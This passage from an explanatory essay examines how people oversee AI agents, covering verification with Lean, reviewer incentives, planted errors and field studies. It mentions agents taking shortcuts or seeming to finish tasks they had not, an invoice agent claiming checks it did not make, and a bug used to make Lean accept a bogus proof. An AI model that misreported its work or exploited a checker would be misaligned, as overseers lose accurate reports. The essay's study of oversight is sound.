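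Goel and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 pairs of small open models on 15 language tasks. The stronger models began with an average accuracy of 75.1 per cent, while their weaker teachers, which had already been trained on the tasks, scored 79.2 per cent. After learning from those teachers, the stronger models reached 82.5 per cent, compared with 86.3 per cent when they learned from correct labels. They gained more when their errors differed more from their teachers' errors, so shared mistakes limit this method as they limit a second reviewer.

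A bright trainee can likewise surpass a mediocre instructor, but the instructor would have trouble telling whether the trainee had learned the subject or what pleases the instructor. A developer who can't check an agent's answers has the same problem.

### Work that a computer can check

A computer can check some kinds of work, so nobody has to trust the agent or its reviewer. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents, with one researcher in charge, wrote it in 11 days. The proof contains 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines, according to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University lab whose researchers helped build the software that organised the work. A person reading 1,000 lines a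 day would need more than 35 years to finish it.

The agents wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check that every step follows from the ones before, so nobody has to check the steps themselves. The agents split the theorem into a tree of smaller statements and worked on many at once. If an agent stated one of these badly, the others might waste time on it, but Lean would not accept the final theorem unless every step in its proof was valid. This task decomposition had an exact check on how the pieces fit together, and the book summaries and the three invoices had no such check.

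People still had to check that the agents had proved the right theorem. Anthropic reports that humans wrote no mathematics except the one-line statement of the theorem. If that line had contained a mistake, Lean could have certified a valid proof of a different theorem. Anthropic therefore used another program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and confirmed that the proof assumed only Lean's three standard axioms.

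Someone also has to check the program that checks the proofs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the security company used a bug in Lean to make it accept a bogus proof a few lines long. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, and it gives no reason to doubt Anthropic's proof, which closely follows the argument that Andrew Wiles published in 1995. Still, it is far easier to examine one checking program thoroughly than 13 million lines of proof, and everyone who uses Lean benefits from the fix.

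Tomašev and colleagues call this kind of delegation "trustless" and contrast it with open-ended research, which needs either a trusted worker or expensive oversight. Very few jobs have anything like a proof checker. Programmers can prove that some software meets a formal specification, but somebody has to write the specification, and most software has none.

The finance manager can use a short program to check part of the invoice job. It can confirm that the invoice, order and delivery note show the same quantities and prices, and that nobody has paid the bill before. But no program can confirm from those documents that the goods reached the warehouse in good condition. In the customs job, a program could check the duty arithmetic, but it couldn't prove that a paddling pool counts as a toy.

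## Do human supervisors keep checking?

Software can check only part of the invoice job, so the finance manager has to keep checking the agent's work, even after months of finding nothing wrong.

People find it hard to keep checking for problems, with or without AI. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people looked for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled luggage scans. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. A machine that performs steadily can also make people less watchful. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues had people run a flight simulation while an automatic system monitored the engines. People noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it varied.

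Users of AI agents check differently as they gain experience. Anthropic's study of Claude Code sessions found that new users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They seem to have stopped approving every action and started intervening when something looked wrong, which may be a better use of their time. The study couldn't show how many mistakes they missed.

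### Why better agents get less checking

A reviewer also has less to gain from checking as the agent improves. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by two Wharton professors, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. As an AI system becomes more reliable, it can cost a firm more to motivate people to oversee it, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, set out the problem in a simple model. An AI system gets a case wrong with probability *p*. A reviewer puts in effort *e*, which catches an error with probability *q*(*e*). The share of cases that end up wrong is

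*p*(1 − *q*(*e*)).

If an AI system makes mistakes at rate *p*, a reviewer who approves everything without looking is still right 1 − *p* of the time. The reviewer's effort changes the result only when the system has made a mistake, so the benefit of that effort shrinks as *p* falls.

Suppose the clerk who used to approve the firm's 400 monthly invoices now checks the agent's decisions, and the manager pays him $10 for each one that ends up correct. If he puts in effort *e*, between 0 and 1, he catches that share of the agent's errors, at a cost to him of 2*e*² dollars per invoice in time and tedium. His effort therefore earns him

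10·*p*·*e* − 2*e*²

per invoice, which is highest when *e* is 2.5 times *p*. The last column of the table shows what the manager would have to pay him per correct invoice to make catching half the errors worth his while.

| Agent's error rate | Errors in 400 invoices | Share the clerk catches | Errors that slip through | Pay needed for him to catch half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 50% | 40 | $10 |
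| 10% | 40 | 25% | 30 | $20 |
| 2% | 8 | 5% | 7.6 | $100 |
| 1% | 4 | 2.5% | 3.9 | $200 |

The firm still gains from the better agent, because about four errors go uncaught instead of 40. Checking less may also be sensible. If a wrong payment costs the firm $20 and the agent errs once in a hundred, the firm would want the clerk to catch only 5 per cent of the errors, since more effort would cost more than it saved. If a wrong payment costs $400, the firm would want him to check every invoice as carefully as he can, but his pay gives him almost no reason to do so.

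The clerk may also be slow to notice if the agent gets worse. Suppose the vendor releases a new version whose error rate is 10 per cent instead of 1. If he knew, he would check more closely and catch ten of the resulting 40 errors, but if he keeps checking as lightly as before, he will catch only one.

Yin and colleagues prove that the problem doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If a reviewer who is indifferent to risk earns a fixed amount for each correct result, his expected pay has to rise at least in proportion to 1/*p* to sustain a given level of effort. More elaborate schemes, such as bonuses based on random spot checks or on agreement with other reviewers, don't solve the problem. As long as pay depends only on the accuracy of the final work, it has to grow without limit as the AI system approaches perfection.

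The proof assumes that the reviewer cares only about money and effort, and that the firm can't fine him. Real clerks often behave better than these assumptions predict. In Nagin's study of the fundraising company, a substantial share of callers didn't exploit laxer monitoring. A clerk may also fear dismissal if a large fraud gets past him.

Still, a firm can't assume that everyone it assigns to check will do so. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who decides what to delegate and how hard to check the result. They find that tiny differences in people's ability to verify AI output can lead to sharply different behaviour. Of two clerks with almost the same skill at checking, one might check carefully while the other delegates too much and hardly checks. This can happen even if neither is lazy or biased, and even as the AI system improves.

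### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues' remedy is to add errors on purpose. The firm picks a small share of cases at random, makes the AI system give an answer the firm knows is wrong, and pays reviewers a bonus for each of these errors they correct. The reward for effort then depends on how many errors the firm plants rather than how many the system makes by itself.

In the invoice example, the manager could plant errors in 20 of the 400 decisions and pay the clerk $40 for each planted error he catches. The clerk's best choice would then be to check carefully enough to catch half of all errors, and the bonuses would cost the manager about $400 a month no matter how accurate the agent became. If she paid for correct results instead, getting the same effort from him would cost nearly $40,000 a month with an agent that errs 2 per cent of the time.

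A simpler alternative is for the manager to pay the clerk a bounty for each genuine error he finds. By the same arithmetic, the bounty would have to be $100 with that agent, but she would pay it only about four times a month, so it would also cost about $400. With a very good agent, though, the clerk might go a year without earning a bounty. Planted errors keep him in practice, and the manager can also use them to estimate how much he misses. If he catches ten out of 20, his true rate is probably between 30 and 70 per cent, and a few more months of planted errors would narrow that range.

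Airports use scanning software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags, to keep screeners alert and check who misses them.

Planted errors work only if the reviewer can't tell them from real ones. If every planted invoice has an absurd total, the clerk will learn to look for absurd totals. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the system's past mistakes, although a firm with a good agent may not have many. The manager also has to make sure that no planted error leads to a payment. She has the same reasons as the clerk to skimp on checking, so somebody else should plant a few errors for her to find.

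### Calling the agent an employee

A reviewer's effort may also depend on whether she sees the mistakes as her own. A manager who drafts a budget with a spreadsheet expects to answer for any errors in it. If a subordinate drafts the budget, she may feel that the errors are his.

Companies increasingly present AI agents as subordinates. For *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance. Thirty-one per cent said their leaders described AI as an employee or teammate, and 23 per cent said their organisation listed AI agents on its organisation or workflow charts. The paper illustrates the practice with an imaginary invoice agent called Heath Ledger, which has a job title and monthly performance reviews but can't release a payment until a manager signs off.

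In January 2026, the researchers gave each manager five documents containing deliberate errors and 20 minutes to review as many as possible. HR managers reviewed job descriptions, and finance managers reviewed budgets. The researchers told one group that an AI tool had produced the drafts, a second that they came from an AI employee called ALEX-3, and a third that they came from a human employee called Alex. Within each profession, the documents were identical across groups. The final analysis included 813 managers.

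In the full sample, the AI-employee label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. In the March draft of the paper, its average effect on finding errors was 0.3 of a percentage point, with a 95 per cent range from about four points worse to three points better. Based on this experiment, a large effect on managers in general is unlikely.

The researchers did find effects among managers whose organisation charts already listed agents. The table gives the draft's estimates for this subgroup. The accuracy score combines the share of errors that managers caught with the share of their corrections that were right, as Trinh and colleagues' score did for agents' questions.

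| Outcome | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in finding errors | 44% | 37% |
| Asked for further review when asking could cost them | 50% | 72% |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 51% | 42% |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19% | 27% |

Accuracy fell by seven points, or 16 per cent of the starting score, and requests for review rose by 22 points, or 44 per cent. Dunham (2026), in *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, gives the same 16 per cent from the July 2026 version. Wiles told Dunham that these managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road."

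Some coverage made the result sound much more general than it was. In *AI agents are not your “coworkers”*, O'Donnell (2026) wrote for MIT Technology Review that people caught 18 per cent fewer errors when they thought the work came from an AI employee. O'Donnell didn't mention that the effect was confined to a subgroup, or that the full sample showed no significant effect. Dunham did report that the label barely mattered to most managers, and so did Krass in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

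### How far to trust the subgroup

About 190 of the 813 managers would have belonged to the subgroup, or roughly 60 for each label, so the estimates are imprecise. The draft finds that the AI-employee label lowered accuracy by 8.4 points more in this subgroup than among other managers, with a 95 per cent range from about one point to 16. The evidence on requests for review is firmer, with a difference of 25 points and a range from 8 to 42. The differences in how managers assigned responsibility are not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

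Researchers can also find a subgroup effect by chance if they check enough subgroups. The public part of the study's registration, Bedard (2026), *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, lists the outcomes and the groups that the researchers balanced across the three labels, but it doesn't mention organisation charts. Heil (2026), in a blog post on a later version of the paper, notes that the organisation-chart split wasn't the main subgroup analysis registered in advance. The draft also reports splits by daily AI use, industry and company size, none of which showed the same pattern. If there were no real subgroup effects, four independent splits would produce at least one false positive about 19 per cent of the time. But the researchers had a reason to expect this result, since a manager is more likely to take an AI employee seriously if her firm has some.

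The researchers randomly assigned the labels but not the charts, so the chart may not cause the effect, even if the effect is real. Firms with agents on their charts were larger and more enthusiastic about AI, and the managers from those firms were more junior.

The descriptions given to the two groups also differed in more than the AI's job title. Finance managers in the tool group read that they had drafted the budgets themselves with a tool they had recently started using, while those in the AI-employee group read that ALEX-3 had been on their team for six months. People might reasonably check an AI they had just started using more closely than one they had worked with for six months, regardless of what it was called.

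The extra requests for review may have been partly justified. Managers gained by asking for one if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost if they had caught more. Managers in the subgroup caught well under half on average, so asking was often the right choice. In the draft, labeling the AI an employee rather than a tool made managers' requests match their performance more often. The experiment stopped before any second review, so it is unknown whether a second reviewer would have made up for the weaker checking.

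Managers missed most of the errors, a more certain result that got less attention. Those in the tool group caught only about 41 per cent, and those who thought a human had written the documents did no better. They had about four minutes per document and little at stake, so managers may do better at work. But a firm that relies on a manager's signature should worry more about these missed errors than about the seven-point difference, which may depend on a label.

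Wiles and colleagues recommend that firms make a specific person accountable for each agent's work and set minimum standards for reviewing important decisions. Both measures are inexpensive and sensible even if the subgroup effect turns out to be due to chance. In the invoice job, the standard might require whoever approves a payment above $5,000 to open the delivery note first, and software can record whether they did.

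### How many agents can one person supervise?

A conscientious supervisor can still run out of time. Management writers have long argued about how wide a manager's span of control can be. In 1933 the consultant V. A. Graicunas pointed out that a manager has to deal with relationships among her subordinates as well as with each person. By his count, *n* subordinates create

*n*(2ⁿ⁻¹ + *n* − 1)

relationships, so five people create 100 and a sixth raises the number to 222. Nobody manages all of these in practice, and many managers have far more than six subordinates. But the formula explains why ten clerks who depend on one another are harder to supervise than ten who each do the same separate job.

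Agents that work separately put a simpler limit on the supervisor, which is her time. In 2005 Jacob Crandall and co-authors proposed a formula for people who control several robots. If a robot can work acceptably for a time *N* before it needs attention, and then needs attention for a time *I*, one person can handle about

*N*/*I* + 1

robots. Suppose an invoice agent works for 27 minutes on a batch that takes the manager three minutes to check. She can keep ten such agents busy. If a faster model finishes the batch in six minutes and the check still takes three, she can keep only three busy. Either way she gets through 20 batches an hour, because her checking sets the pace. Mollick's calculation of the time saved by delegating runs into the same limit.

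A supervisor who wants more than this has to check less of each batch. Aghion and Tirole predicted this when they listed overload and a wide span of control among the causes of rubber-stamping.

Programmers already use AI to write far more code than one person can read. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, into the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and the translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising.

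A study of code review at Cisco, published in 2006 by the software company SmartBear, found that reviewers caught far fewer defects when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. At that speed, reading 535,000 lines would take 1,070 hours, or 134 eight-hour days. To read them in 11 such days, the engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute while doing nothing else.

In a job like this, automatic tests have to replace reading. Translations are unusually well suited to such tests because the old program shows what the new one should do. Engineers can give both versions the same input and investigate only where the results differ, instead of reading every line. AI reviewers can read the rest, though they have the weaknesses that Cuadron and Gupta found.

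However, tests catch only what they cover. A new security hole might not change any result that an existing test compares, and code that passes every test may still be hard for people to maintain. Most work also has no old version to compare with. The finance manager can get part of the same benefit by reconciling each month's payments with suppliers' statements, which would expose a double payment without anyone rereading the invoices. But this wouldn't expose a fake supplier, because the fraudster would write the statements too.

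### What supervisors run into

Experiments and formulas leave out much of what makes oversight difficult at work. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there turn ordinary research work, such as running an analysis or drawing a plot, into tasks they can give repeatedly to agents such as Claude Code and Codex, to learn whether an agent completes them in a way that scientists would accept.

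The team examines the agents' outputs, logs and failures afterwards instead of watching them work. In the cases Passi and Singh describe, an agent seemed to have finished a task, but closer review revealed a problem such as a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. A supervisor who looked only at the finished plot could have missed these problems. Similarly, an invoice agent might report that all 400 invoices match their orders when it has compared only the totals.

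Passi and Singh argue that a supervisor needs four things before her presence does any good:

- enough knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail
- a clear enough view of what it is doing
- real control over its behaviour
- the chance to intervene before a small mistake becomes a serious one

A pause button gives her only the last of these, and it is little use if she can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh add that a highly reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its failures are harder to notice. That fits both Parasuraman's experiment and Yin and colleagues' model.

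Passi and Singh also see a danger in making one person responsible for each agent, as Wiles and colleagues recommend. If a firm names the finance manager as the agent's owner but gives her no time to check it and no power to change its settings, she will take the blame for failures she couldn't have prevented. Passi and Singh therefore want firms to assign oversight only if they also provide the time, training and authority to carry it out. They also want the companies that build agents to make results easier to trace back to the steps that produced them.

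Fieldwork of this kind can show how a mistake gets past a capable person and what she would have needed to catch it, but not how often this happens. The laboratory's staff evaluate agents as part of their job, so they probably check more carefully than a busy finance department would. But they also design tasks to find out where agents fail, which may produce more failures than ordinary work does.

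Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, looked for failures across a much wider range of work. They analysed 163,487 Reddit posts about using AI agents and sorted the reported failures into 23 categories, in seven groups. They also studied 73 experienced users to learn how common and serious each kind of failure was for them and how they dealt with it.

This many posts can reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to test in a laboratory. But the posts are a poor guide to failure rates, because people seldom write about an agent that did what they asked. The 73 users provide some of the missing context, but they are long-time users, who may be better than beginners at avoiding problems or more willing to put up with them.

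Both parts of the study also depend on someone noticing that something went wrong. If an agent paid a false invoice and the manager approved it without looking, nobody would know to post about it. To find out how many failures supervisors miss, researchers would have to plant errors in the everyday work of real firms and count how many the supervisors caught.
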